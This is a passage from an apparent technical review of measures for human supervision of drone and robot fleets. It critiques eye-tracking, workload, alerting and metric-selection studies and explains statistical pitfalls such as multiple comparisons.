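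This is a problem for the fan-out formulas, which assume that each vehicle regularly needs some of the operator's time. If a drone can fly its route and handle ordinary problems alone, adding another may create almost no work. The limit on fleet size would then depend on how often drones need individual help and how many need it at once.

The evaluation did not test that limit, because its unexpected events were crewed aircraft and bad weather, not faults in individual drones. All six pilots also did the session with more drones second, so practice could have hidden an increase in demand. Adams and colleagues write that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones harm performance, but that claim is too strong given the small sample and fixed session order.

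The weather task shows why a steady gaze pattern isn't enough to prove that a fleet is safe to supervise. Most pilots knew roughly when a new weather report would arrive but often took some time to notice it. A few still hadn't paused the service when the researchers asked about its status later in the task.

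## Do eye-movement measures predict performance?

A gaze measure can respond to workload without predicting which operators will do well or when one is about to make a mistake. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scan-based eye tracking measures are predictive of workload transition performance*, looked for a link between gaze and performance. They used the same simulator and tasks as the 2020 experiment, in which the main task was to spot targets in up to 16 drone feeds while also doing secondary tasks.

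Sixty student naval aviators each completed three 15-minute sessions in which the number of active feeds repeatedly rose from low to high. It rose by one feed every ten seconds in the slow session, by one to three feeds every ten seconds in the medium session, and all at once in the fast session. The researchers excluded people with more than 20% of their gaze data missing and ignored the first session of those who had done poorly in training. This left 95 sessions (32 slow, 34 medium and 29 fast) from 40 people.

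### Linking gaze to a performance curve

Devlin and colleagues divided each session into ten-second steps and fitted growth-curve models, which describe how performance changes over time while allowing for differences between people. In simplified form, the performance of person *i* at time *t* is

y<sub>i</sub>(t) = b<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub>t + terms in higher powers of t,

where b<sub>i</sub> is the person's average level and s<sub>i</sub> is the overall trend. A gaze measure G<sub>i</sub> can enter the model in two places:

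- Average level: b<sub>i</sub> = b + gG<sub>i</sub> + u<sub>i</sub>
- Trend: s<sub>i</sub> = s + hG<sub>i</sub>

Here u<sub>i</sub> is the part of the person's average that gaze does not explain. For accuracy, a negative g means people with a higher gaze score found fewer targets overall, and a negative h means their accuracy fell faster or rose more slowly.

The researchers tried five measures in both places: spatial density, stationary gaze entropy, transition rate, gaze transition entropy and mean fixation duration. The table shows how performance on the main task differed when a measure was one standard deviation higher.

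| Rise in load | Performance | Stationary gaze entropy | Other gaze measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Accuracy | 4.9% lower | 3.7% higher with longer fixations; 3.8% lower with higher spatial density |
| Slow | Response time | Slowed by 0.20 s more during the session | 0.09 s shorter with longer fixations |
| Medium | Accuracy | 5.5% lower | None |
| Medium | Response time | 0.11 s longer | None |
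| Fast | Accuracy | 4.1% lower | 3.6% higher with longer fixations; 0.64% less decline with a higher transition rate |
| Fast | Response time | No link | None |

In every model that retained a gaze measure, people who spread their gaze more evenly over the display's panels performed worse. No model retained gaze transition entropy. The selection procedure chose it twice, but it was not significant either time (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079).

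The results for transition rate are mixed. In the study by Devlin and colleagues, people who shifted their gaze more often found fewer targets on average, although their accuracy declined less during the session. The negative estimate for average accuracy conflicts with the conclusion in the paper's summary that frequent gaze shifts went with better average accuracy when load rose fast.

### What "predictive" means here

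The researchers calculated each gaze measure once, over the whole 15 minutes in which they measured performance. The study therefore found an association within the same session, which is the weakest of the three senses of prediction. It did not use gaze in the first five minutes to forecast accuracy in the next ten. The paper also reports no test of the models on people or sessions left out of the fitting, so it doesn't show how well the models would work for a new operator.

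The selection thresholds were lenient. When choosing the shape of the performance curves, the researchers kept a term if removing it made the fit significantly worse at a level of 0.20. They used a level of 0.10 both to accept a link between gaze and the trend and to judge whether the final model was better than one without gaze. The accuracy model for fast rises passed that final comparison only because the threshold was 0.10 (p = 0.095).

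Each of the six models had two places for each of the five gaze measures, making 60 possible links. If gaze were unrelated to performance, we would expect four or five links to pass the thresholds by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for stationary entropy, though, because its link to performance had the same direction in all five models that kept any gaze measure. These five results are not independent, since many of the same people supplied data for all three rates.

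Some of the individual results are also less certain than they look. In the accuracy model for medium rises, the estimate for stationary entropy is 21 times its standard error, but the improvement in fit from adding entropy implies a ratio of only about 3.4. The two ratios should roughly agree, so the published standard error is probably much too small. A ratio of 3.4 is still good evidence of an association.

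The association probably exists because, as Devlin and colleagues suggest, people did well when they mostly looked at the video panel, the only place where targets appeared. In the slow sessions, average entropy was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. If people divided their other looks equally among the remaining four panels, about 70% of looks went to the video panel. At an entropy one standard deviation higher, that share would be about 65%.

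Unsurprisingly, people who looked at the videos less found fewer targets in them. They may also have stopped leaks and answered messages faster, but the study did not model performance on these secondary tasks. Its advice to designers, to direct attention to the main task and minimise it elsewhere, is therefore based on only part of the operator's job. The experiment also did not test a display redesigned this way, so it is unclear whether drawing people's eyes to the videos would improve their accuracy.

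### Why the sign reverses

The 2020 experiment seems to contradict this result. Students found the most targets at low load, when their stationary entropy was also highest. More evenly spread gaze therefore went with better accuracy when the researchers compared load conditions, but with worse accuracy when they compared people.

Both can be true, because load affects accuracy directly as well as through gaze. Suppose three operators each work at both levels of load:

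| Operator | Entropy, low load | Accuracy, low load | Entropy, high load | Accuracy, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 88% | 0.50 | 63% |
| B | 0.70 | 84% | 0.60 | 58% |
| C | 0.80 | 80% | 0.70 | 53% |
| Average | 0.70 | 84% | 0.60 | 58% |

At either level of load, an operator whose entropy is 0.10 higher finds 4 or 5 percentage points fewer targets. At low load, average entropy is 0.10 higher than at high load, but accuracy is also 26 points higher. The wider spread of gaze still lowers accuracy by about 4.5 points, but having far fewer feeds to watch raises it by about 30.

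A system that uses entropy as a warning would have to compare each operator's entropy with what is normal at the current load. An alarm set to go off above 0.65 would flag operators B and C at low load, when both are finding at least 80% of targets. At high load it would flag only operator C, although all three operators are missing more than a third of the targets.

The actual conditions in the 2020 study were less tidy than this example. Entropy was higher and accuracy lower under constant high load than when load rose gradually, which matches the direction of the relationship between people. Devlin and colleagues treat the 2020 findings as support for their own because students did the secondary tasks better, and had lower entropy, when load kept changing than when it was constant. That is reasonable for the secondary tasks, but the reversal in the main task remains.

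Fixation duration also shows that a measure's sensitivity to load can differ from its ability to distinguish good operators from poor ones. It did not differ significantly between load conditions in the 2020 study, but people with longer fixations were more accurate in the slow and fast sessions of the 2022 study. An analyst who chose measures only for their sensitivity to load would have discarded fixation duration after the 2020 study.

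A warning system needs a third comparison, between the same operator's good and bad minutes. An operator whose gaze is always widely spread may be less accurate than a colleague but no worse than usual. Both experiments calculated entropy only once per session, so their entropy analyses could not make this comparison. Devlin and colleagues suggest modelling gaze and performance together as both change over time, which they expect would require more than 100 participants.

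### Focal and ambient gaze

A measure called coefficient K can follow changes within a session. It separates focal attention, in which people look at details, from ambient attention, in which they get an overview. Focal attention usually combines long fixations with short jumps of the eyes, and ambient attention combines short fixations with long jumps. For each fixation,

K<sub>i</sub> = (d<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>d</sub>)/σ<sub>d</sub> − (a<sub>i+1</sub> − μ<sub>a</sub>)/σ<sub>a</sub>,

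where d<sub>i</sub> is how long the fixation lasts and a<sub>i+1</sub> is the length of the jump that follows. The μ and σ terms are the means and standard deviations for the whole data set. The analyst then averages K over all the fixations in a period.

Suppose fixations average 250 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 100, and jumps average 300 pixels with a standard deviation of 200. A 350-millisecond fixation is one standard deviation above average, and if the jump that follows is 100 pixels, it is one below, so the result is 1 − (−1) = 2, which is focal. A 150-millisecond fixation followed by a 500-pixel jump gives −1 − 1 = −2, which is ambient.

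Devlin, Byham and Riggs (2021), in *Does What We See Shape History?*, applied the coefficient to 19 students from the 2020 experiment, using the sessions with gradual and sudden rises in load. The coefficient averaged −0.08 when load was low and 0.048 when load was high, a significant difference. They interpret this as ambient attention at low load and focal attention at high load.

The difference in K between periods is informative, but the opposite signs follow from the formula. It compares every fixation and jump with the average for the data set, so K averages about zero overall, and if one kind of period is above average, another has to be below it. A live system would also need the averages in advance, and the same operator could be rated focal using one group's averages and ambient using another's.

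The link with performance comes from the session with gradual rises, which contained five short periods of low load:

| Low-load period | Coefficient K | Targets found | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.19 | 99% | 1.98 s |
| 2 | 0.15 | 86% | 2.23 s |
| 3 | −0.13 | 85% | 2.99 s |
| 4 | −0.15 | 88% | 2.74 s |
| 5 | −0.02 | 81% | 3.06 s |

Accuracy dropped in the second period, when K peaked, and never returned to its initial level. Devlin and colleagues (2021) suggest that focusing too narrowly during low load may have immediate and lasting effects on performance. But K indicated ambient viewing again by the third period, while responses slowed further. The researchers compared the two trends by eye and did not test whether the students whose K rose most were those whose accuracy fell most.

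Each of these periods also lasted only 20 seconds. Three to five feeds were active at a time, each showing for ten seconds, and about one in five contained a target, so a student would have had only one or two targets to find. Fatigue or a few difficult targets could explain the pattern equally well. The researchers recommend repeating the study with more people and low-load periods of different lengths.

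### Recognising a hard task is not predicting a mistake

Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and elsewhere have also used eye data to estimate how hard an operator's current task is. In *Using machine learning and real-time workload assessment* (Monfort, Sibley and Coyne, 2016), 20 people managed several simulated drones at varying levels of difficulty. Software classified their workload every 60 seconds from pupil measurements and behaviour, with an overall accuracy of 78%.

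The researchers wanted a system that could pass new tasks to whichever operator had capacity to spare. The classifier could help, but it predicts the difficulty they had set, not how well the operator copes. An operator who finds 75% of the targets in a difficult period and one who finds 45% should both be classified as "high workload". In many control rooms, the software already knows how many vehicles are active and how often they need help, so an eye tracker would have to improve on that information to be useful. Pupil size also responds to light, as Moacdieh and colleagues point out, so a bright video feed could affect the estimate.

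Coyne and Sibley (2015), in *Impact of Task Load and Gaze on Situation Awareness*, came closer to measuring what operators knew. Twenty people each completed two 20-minute missions with three levels of load, set by how often events required a response. During each level, the researchers paused the simulation, scattered the drones and targets at random over the map, and asked the operator to put them back where they had been.

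At high load, people spent less time looking at the map and reconstructed it less accurately. Coyne and Sibley conclude that gaze "may be a useful predictor" of situation awareness. Looking less at the map plausibly made it harder to remember where the drones were, but both results compare levels of load, so the extra events could have reduced map-viewing and memory separately. The evidence would be stronger if, at the same level of load, people who looked at the map more also remembered it better.

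### Warning the operator before a drone is damaged

Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic Operator Overload*, developed a model that tries to predict a specific failure in real time. Its purpose is to detect when an operator is about to let a drone fly into a hazard area and suffer damage. The inputs adapt ideas from the fan-out formulas, as Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, explained in 2013:

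| Idea from fan-out | Input to the model |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time from when the drone's path first crosses a hazard to when the drone would reach it |
| Unnoticed wait | How long the operator took to look at the objects involved |
| Queue wait | How many fixations the operator made on irrelevant objects |

Suppose two drones are each 25 seconds from a hazard. The operator looked at the first as soon as its path became dangerous, but has been looking at other parts of the screen instead of the second. The time pressure is the same, but the operator is more likely to forget the second drone. Stationary entropy could not distinguish between them, because it does not depend on which drone the operator looked at.

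In the 2013 experiments, each operator supervised five drones on a map with 18 hazard areas, one of which moved every four seconds. Operators could re-route the drones around the hazards. When a drone reached its target, the operator had to search a photograph and could not control the map until the search was finished, while the other drones kept flying. The model recalculated the probability of damage every half-second, and the hazard flashed blue if that probability rose above a threshold.

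Breslow and colleagues report that the model "generalized well to variants of the baseline task" and that its alerts halved the damage rate compared with no alerts. This goes well beyond an association within a session, because the software made its predictions in time for the operator to act on them. The reduction in damage does not show how often the alerts were right, because a system that gives many unnecessary alerts can also prevent damage.

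### Does the warning need an eye tracker?

Comparing the alerts with no alerts also does not show whether the gaze data contributed anything. Gartenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with stricter comparisons, in which students completed two ten-minute sessions.

The first, with 22 students, kept the timing of the alerts the same but flashed them on the dangerous hazard for one group and on a randomly chosen hazard for the other. Drones suffered damage an average of 1.86 times with the accurate alerts and 3.95 times with the random ones (p < 0.05). Students looked at 61% of the accurate alerts but only 25% of the random ones. This shows that an alert needs to point to the right place, but the comparison probably overstates the model's benefit, because a random alert can draw the operator away from a real problem.

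The second experiment, with 45 students, was a better test of the gaze data. It compared the model with a simple alert that flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard, wherever the operator was looking.

| | Gaze-based alert | Simple alert |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before possible contact | 26.8 s | 40.9 s |
| Average number of times drones suffered damage | 3.77 | 2.70 |
| Time from looking at the alert to acting | 5.5 s | 7.3 s |
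| Times the operator looked, then dealt with something else | 5.3 | 12.2 |

The difference in damage was not significant (p = 0.31), and average damage was slightly lower with the simple alert. Gartenberg and colleagues describe performance with the two alerts as the same, but the results were too variable to rule out a useful advantage for either. Damage with the gaze-based alert was twice as high as in the first experiment, and almost as high as it had been with the random alerts. Groups of students evidently vary a great deal, so comparing results across the experiments would be unwise.

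The alerts did change the kinds of mistakes operators made. With the early alert, operators more often saw the problem, turned to something else and failed to return in time. With the later, gaze-based alert, there was weaker evidence that they more often failed to look at all (p = 0.07). Gartenberg and colleagues suggest later alerts for complicated tasks that strain the operator's memory, and earlier ones for simpler tasks where the main difficulty is noticing a problem.

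This comparison changed both the alert's timing and its use of gaze data. Testing an alert that ignores gaze and flashes about 27 seconds before contact would separate their effects. If that alert worked as well as the model, the benefit would come from the delay, not the eye tracker. Gaze data could still be valuable in a busier mission, because a simple alert flashes even for a danger the operator is already dealing with, and with many drones such alerts could become a burden.

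### A gaze-driven aid in a larger control room

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, January 2026) tested a simpler rule in a more realistic setting. Twenty-five people, mostly students with military training, each acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy. The commander worked with three computer-simulated operators, each in charge of a drone, and followed the mission on three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. The software added a message, a colour change or a blinking box only if the commander did not look at a critical change on the main map display within three seconds.

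This software uses gaze to decide whether a commander needs a reminder about a change, not to predict mistakes. It treats a change as noticed once the commander has looked at it, so a commander who looked without noticing would get no reminder.

Each commander completed one mission with the aid and one without. The score out of 100 combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the reporting of late air strikes (15%). Commanders scored higher with the aid (p = 0.013), but the difference depended on which mission came first (p = 0.035). Those who started without the aid scored much higher once they had it (p < 0.001), while those who started with it scored about the same in both missions (p = 0.770).

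Jei and colleagues suggest that the aid may work best for people who already know the task, but ordinary practice could produce the same pattern. If the aid and practice each add 5 points, people who get the aid second gain 10 points, while the two effects cancel out for people who get it first. The overall result is therefore still some evidence of a benefit, as long as using the aid in the first mission did not change how people approached the second. A study with separate groups, which the researchers also recommend, would avoid this problem.

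The other measures reveal little about how the aid helped. It had no significant effect on how soon commanders made their first decision after an interruption. With the aid, commanders spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar (p = 0.046) and their average fixation on it was shorter (p = 0.012), but these were the only significant results among 16 gaze comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, longer and more frequent fixations correlated with worse performance. However, the reported gaze results compare missions with and without the aid, so they can't show that commanders who looked longer did worse under the same conditions.

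In interviews, 88% of the commanders said they had not noticed the cues. Jei and colleagues see this as a good sign that the aid was unobtrusive, and suggest that people may have used the information unconsciously. It could equally mean that many commanders got little from the cues, although a few said a message about a lost drone had prompted them to reassign another. The experiment had no condition in which the same messages appeared regardless of gaze, so we can't tell whether the eye tracker improved on an ordinary alert.

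## Which measures should be used together when they disagree?

Two operators can look identical on most measures of attention and still leave different vehicles waiting. Suppose each supervises four vehicles for 110 seconds. In both sessions, vehicle D asks for help at second 50 and vehicle A at second 60. The logs show these visits:

| Visit | Log 1 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 0–20 s | A, 0–20 s |
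| 2 | B, 25–40 s | B, 25–40 s |
| 3 | C, 45–60 s | D, 50–70 s |
| 4 | A, 65–80 s | C, 75–90 s |
| 5 | D, 90–110 s | A, 95–110 s |

An analyst could summarise them like this:

| Measure | Log 1 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on A, B, C and D | 35, 15, 15 and 20 s | 35, 15, 15 and 20 s |
| Entropy of the time shares (maximum 1) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Utilisation | 77% | 77% |
| Switches | 4 | 4 |
| Mean interaction | 17 s | 17 s |
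| Mean gap between visits | 6.25 s | 6.25 s |
| Wait for A | 5 s | 35 s |
| Wait for D | 40 s | 0 s |
| Total wait | 45 s | 35 s |
| Total if A's seconds cost three times D's | 55 | 105 |

If every second of waiting counts equally, the second operator did better. The two are equal when each second A waits counts a third more than each second D waits, and the first operator did much better if it counts three times as much. A deadline could override these totals. If A was going to enter closed airspace at second 90, the second operator reached it five seconds too late, and a shorter wait for D doesn't make up for that.

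The order of visits also differs, so transition entropy would distinguish the two logs. The first operator goes from A to B once and from A to D once, which gives 0.5 bits. The second operator always goes from a given vehicle to the same next one, which gives 0 bits. But four moves are far too few for a reliable estimate, and neither value shows which vehicle was in trouble.

Which of the two operators did better depends on how much harm each wait does. No measure of attention contains that information, so it has to come from the mission. Researchers should decide how heavily to weight each wait before they see the results, because anyone who can choose the weights afterwards can make either operator look better.

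### Criteria for choosing measures

Donmez, Pina and Cummings (2008), in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics*, propose five criteria:

- *Experimental constraints*: how much time and money the measure takes, and whether it suits the test setting and the stage of development. Researchers can stage a rare emergency in a simulator, for example, but seldom in the field.
- *Comprehensive understanding*: how directly the measure answers the research question, what it adds to the other measures, and whether it helps explain them.
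- *Construct validity*: whether the measure captures what the researcher wants to know, responds when that changes, and separates it from similar things. Sweating, for instance, increases with stress as well as with workload.
- *Statistical efficiency*: whether the experiment will produce enough observations and large enough differences, without too many measures.
- *Measurement technique efficiency*: whether collecting the data disturbs the operator or the task.

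A measure can be invalid in ways that are hard to see in the data. Donmez and colleagues (2008) cite an experiment in which people rated their own situation awareness. About half judged how much information they had attended to and the other half judged how much they thought they had missed, so the same rating meant different things.

In *Metric Selection for Evaluating Human Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, Donmez and Cummings (2010) used the criteria to calculate a score for each measure. A measure's benefit is the sum of W<sub>i</sub> × M<sub>i</sub>, where W<sub>i</sub> is the importance of criterion i and M<sub>i</sub> is how well the measure meets it. The researcher adds up the costs in the same way and subtracts them from the benefit.

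Suppose wait times score 0.9 for closeness to the mission result and 0.3 for explaining causes, while gaze scores 0.3 and 0.8. Their costs, which are subtracted from the weighted scores, are 0.1 and 0.4. With weights of 0.7 for closeness and 0.3 for explanation, wait times total 0.62 and gaze totals 0.05. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, gaze ranks higher, at 0.35 to 0.26. The formula makes the researcher's priorities explicit, but the researcher still has to decide what they should be.

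An experiment with 31 practitioners suggests that the criteria are more useful for reminding people what to consider than for calculating which measure to use. The practitioners chose workload measures for an imaginary drone experiment, then weighted the criteria with two software tools. Among the 15 who had to choose a single measure, 73% had already picked the one the first tool later recommended, and 87% had picked the second tool's recommendation. This agreement is unsurprising because the practitioners supplied both the scores and the weights. They rated the criteria 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness.

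### What the metric classes can and can't do

Ten measures may capture only two or three different things, so Pina and colleagues sort measures into five classes: mission effectiveness, the vehicle's behaviour, the operator's behaviour, the precursors of that behaviour, and collaboration, which includes trust. In this scheme, neglect time describes the vehicle's behaviour. Interaction time describes one part of the operator's behaviour, how efficiently the operator processes information. Switching times, unnoticed waits and gaze describe another part, how the operator allocates attention.

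One rule of thumb is to use at least one measure from every class. But after reviewing their laboratory's experiments, the researchers who proposed it settled on a smaller minimum set, with measures of mission effectiveness, operator behaviour and the precursors of that behaviour. Those experiments had neglected attention allocation, so the review could not show what measuring it adds.

Crandall and Cummings divide measures into three classes: how vehicles behave when the operator interacts with them, how they behave when neglected, and how well the operator allocates attention. They argue that a good set of measures should reveal the limits of both operator and vehicles, include the main indicators of performance, and predict results under new conditions. In their maze missions, sets of measures from only two of the classes did not meet these requirements, and prediction suffered most.

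Choosing one measure per class isn't enough, however. The number of switches and the wait times both belong to attention allocation, but only the wait times separate the two logs. A researcher who ticked off the class by counting switches would have found no difference between the operators. The criteria help with the choice within a class:

| Measures | Cost and setting | What they explain | Main threat to validity | Statistical problem | Intrusion |
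|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect and interaction times | Cheap from a log; a full neglect curve needs lockouts | How much attention a vehicle needs | Distrustful operators return early | Averages hide variation | None from a log; high with lockouts |
| Wait times | Log must include vehicle states | Which requests the operator met late | The log doesn't show why a vehicle waited | Rare long waits; requests never served | None |
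| Agreement with a selection strategy | Log and a model of the mission | Which choices to examine | The model may be wrong | Chance agreement varies with team size | None, unless software enforces the strategy |
| Switching | Cheap from a log | Time lost between vehicles | Useful checks look like indecision | Depends on the number of requests | None |
| Utilisation | Cheap from a log | How busy the operator is | Leaves out silent monitoring | Barely changes near 100% | None |
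| Gaze | Equipment, training and long analysis | Checks that produce no command | Looking is not always attending | Many possible measures; lost data | Low with a desk-mounted tracker, higher with a headset |

When no trustworthy model of the mission exists, Pina and colleagues suggest comparing operators with an expert or with the best performer. This is practical, but it assumes that the best performer succeeded because of the order in which they served the vehicles, when they may have just worked faster.

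### Detail costs money and can change behaviour

The most detailed measures often disturb the operator most. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025), participants wore a microphone and a harness that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Wearing this equipment may be acceptable in a laboratory, but it is harder to justify for a daily shift.

Zhou and colleagues asked participants to talk to the robots while watching them, so that the participants would stay engaged. Some talked continuously and others only gave warnings. The researchers caution that talking may have affected where participants looked, and one participant said that concentrating on speaking made it harder to recall later why they had shifted their gaze.

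Taking one measure can also distort another. If researchers freeze the simulation to ask what the operator knows, the operator gets an unplanned rest and perhaps a hint about what to check next. Wait times after the pause are therefore not comparable with those before it. For this reason, Donmez and colleagues (2008) apply their criteria to the whole set of measures rather than to each one alone. Researchers who need both kinds of data could ask the questions in separate sessions or at the end.

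### Explaining a failure or forecasting one

In log 1, D waits 40 seconds. The operator spends 25 of those seconds serving C or A and the other 15 between visits. To forecast how long vehicles will wait in a larger team, a researcher mainly needs data on many such waits and the interaction and neglect times that produced them, and the reason for this particular wait hardly matters.

Preventing another delay like this requires knowing why it happened. The operator served no vehicle between seconds 80 and 90 while D waited, so the log is blank for that period, but gaze data can help explain it. If the operator never looked at D's icon, a clearer alert might help. If the operator looked at it for eight seconds, they may have been working out what to do, and another alert would be useless.

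Even so, gaze data only narrows down the possible explanations. Zhou and colleagues note that eye tracking alone cannot determine why someone shifted their gaze. It makes sense to collect gaze data for a few sessions in which something went wrong and use logs for the large samples that forecasts need.

### General measures or ones that fit the mission

Researchers can compare waiting times across missions because a second is the same length for a delivery drone and a search robot, but the harm caused by each second of waiting differs. A score that counts one vehicle's seconds three times may therefore be the best measure for one mission and meaningless for another. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by publishing each vehicle's waiting times along with the weighted total, so that others can apply their own weights.

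Gaze patterns may transfer even less well. Zhou and colleagues ranked the robot actions that drew each person's eyes from one robot to the other, and measured agreement between people on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.24 across all 12 people and 0.54 to 0.70 among the four who watched each scenario. Small groups score higher on this scale by chance, but after correcting for that, the average correlation between two people's rankings is still only about 0.17 overall, compared with 0.39 to 0.60 within a scenario. The actions that attract attention evidently differ between settings such as a kitchen and a hallway, so rankings from one are a poor guide to the other.

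The field has not agreed on a standard set of measures. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) found none in their review, *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) still described suitable benchmarks as a significant challenge and criticised an earlier framework for offering no mathematically defined measures. Fan-out remains in use partly because it is easy to calculate for almost any team. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes fan-out as the measure researchers use to estimate how many drones one person can control.

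### More measures, more false findings

Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no real difference, 5% of tests pass this threshold by chance. With k independent measures, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95<sup>k</sup>. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests.

| Measures tested | Chance of at least one false finding | Corrected threshold |
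|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.0125 |
| 9 | 37% | 0.0056 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.0031 |

For example, Jei and colleagues found two significant differences among 16 comparisons of gaze in missions with and without their attention aid. If the comparisons were independent and the aid had no effect on gaze, the chance of finding two or more would be 19%. Neither difference (p = 0.012 and p = 0.046) is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

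Measures of attention usually overlap, which lowers the risk that at least one will give a false finding, but perhaps by less than researchers hope. Von der Malsburg and Angele (2015) simulated 100,000 reading experiments with four correlated gaze measures in *False Positives and Other Statistical Errors in Standard Analyses of Eye Movements*. At least one measure gave a false finding in 14.8% of the experiments, compared with the 18.5% expected if the measures were independent. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

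The correction also reduced the detection rate for real effects by up to about 20 percentage points. Increasing the number of participants and test items from about 25 to about 45 raised that rate by up to 31 points. These figures come from research on reading and won't carry over exactly to drone displays, but they show that a large enough experiment can offset the loss. Many studies of vehicle operators have had only 12 to 20 participants, which makes it more important to test fewer measures.

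Practitioners can misjudge how the number of measures affects the risk of false findings. Of the 16 people who could choose more than one workload measure in Donmez and Cummings's experiment, six answered a question about this incorrectly, and five of those six indicated that the risk rises when researchers use fewer measures. Donmez and Cummings could not tell whether these people misunderstood the statistics or misread the software.

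The reading simulations also suggest that two measures can appear to disagree because one is more variable than the other. The same 20-millisecond effect was present in both measures. It appeared reliably in the length of the first fixation on a word but was significant only about half the time in the more variable measure. Likewise, if an alert significantly shortens waits but has no significant effect on the mission score, the two results may be consistent. Researchers should compare the estimated effects and their confidence intervals before trying to explain a disagreement.

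### Small sets for three purposes

A defensible set has one measure that decides the question and a few that help explain the answer. The researcher names the deciding measure in advance and treats surprises in the others as ideas for the next experiment. The evidence supports roughly these choices:

| Purpose | Deciding measure | Supporting measures |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing interfaces | Mission result, or waits weighted by harm | Interaction time; longest wait; unserved requests; one workload measure |
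| Setting team size | Share of critical deadlines met at each team size | Mission result, including losses; distributions of interaction, neglect and wait times; one workload measure |
| Real-time warning | Harm prevented, compared with a simple alert | Share of failures caught in time; false alerts per hour; time from alert to action |

When measures disagree about which interface is better, the choice should normally be based on the mission result, because a display can do well on one kind of wait and badly on another. This happened in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with the display that highlighted busy periods.

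A mission result based on errors may be too coarse to reveal differences. Pina and colleagues describe an experiment on sound alerts in which people supervised one or four simulated drones. Nobody missed a late arrival, so counting missed arrivals could not distinguish the alerts, but reaction times differed between them. The researchers also measured workload with both a secondary task and a questionnaire, and the two led to the same conclusion, so one would have been enough.

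When errors are likely to be this rare, the mission score will hardly vary, so weighted waits are a better deciding measure. Agreement with a selection strategy should stay out of the main comparison unless the interface is meant to change which vehicle operators choose. Recording gaze is worth the expense if the designers have a specific question about what operators look at, such as whether they notice a new fuel warning, and if the areas of interest show which vehicle they are looking at.

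Adding vehicles may keep raising the mission score even after the team has become too large for one operator to control safely. Evaluators can detect this from the share of critical deadlines met, provided they decide beforehand what share is acceptable. If misses are rare, the test needs many deadlines. Even with no misses in 100 independent deadlines, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

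Fan-out is useful for choosing which team sizes to test, but the tests should cover several sizes, because neglect times and operators' choices change as the team grows. The tests should also measure workload, because the number of robots a person can supervise doesn't show whether that person is overloaded. According to *GURU* (2026), field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that one person could supervise 100 robots of different types, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

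Real-time warnings need inputs that are available within seconds, which rules out questionnaires and whole-session averages. For each vehicle, the software needs to estimate the time left before harm, the time needed to prevent it, and whether the operator has already started to respond. It also needs a count of the other urgent requests waiting. Recent gaze could show whether the operator has looked at the problem, but it should be included only if it produces better results than an alert with the same timing and no eye tracker.

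*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) offers some ways to judge what follows an alert from an exploring robot. Its alert success rate is the share of alerts that lead to an intervention and measurable progress before the next alert or the end of the session. Recovery time runs from the alert until the robot resumes effective exploration. The study also divides the area explored by the number of alerts, but that ratio does not show what the alerts caused. A robot that explores well and rarely asks for help would score highly even if its few alerts were useless.

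None of these three measures directly counts the failures that came without an alert, so evaluating a warning system also requires that count. It requires a count of false alerts too, because when trouble is rare, even a low false-alert rate can make most alerts wrong. Suppose a drone is heading for harm in 20 of every 1,000 minutes. Software that catches 90% of those minutes and gives a false alert in 5% of the others will produce 18 correct alerts and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its alerts will be right. Cutting the false-alert rate to 1% would raise that share to about 65%, but the software would catch no more failures.
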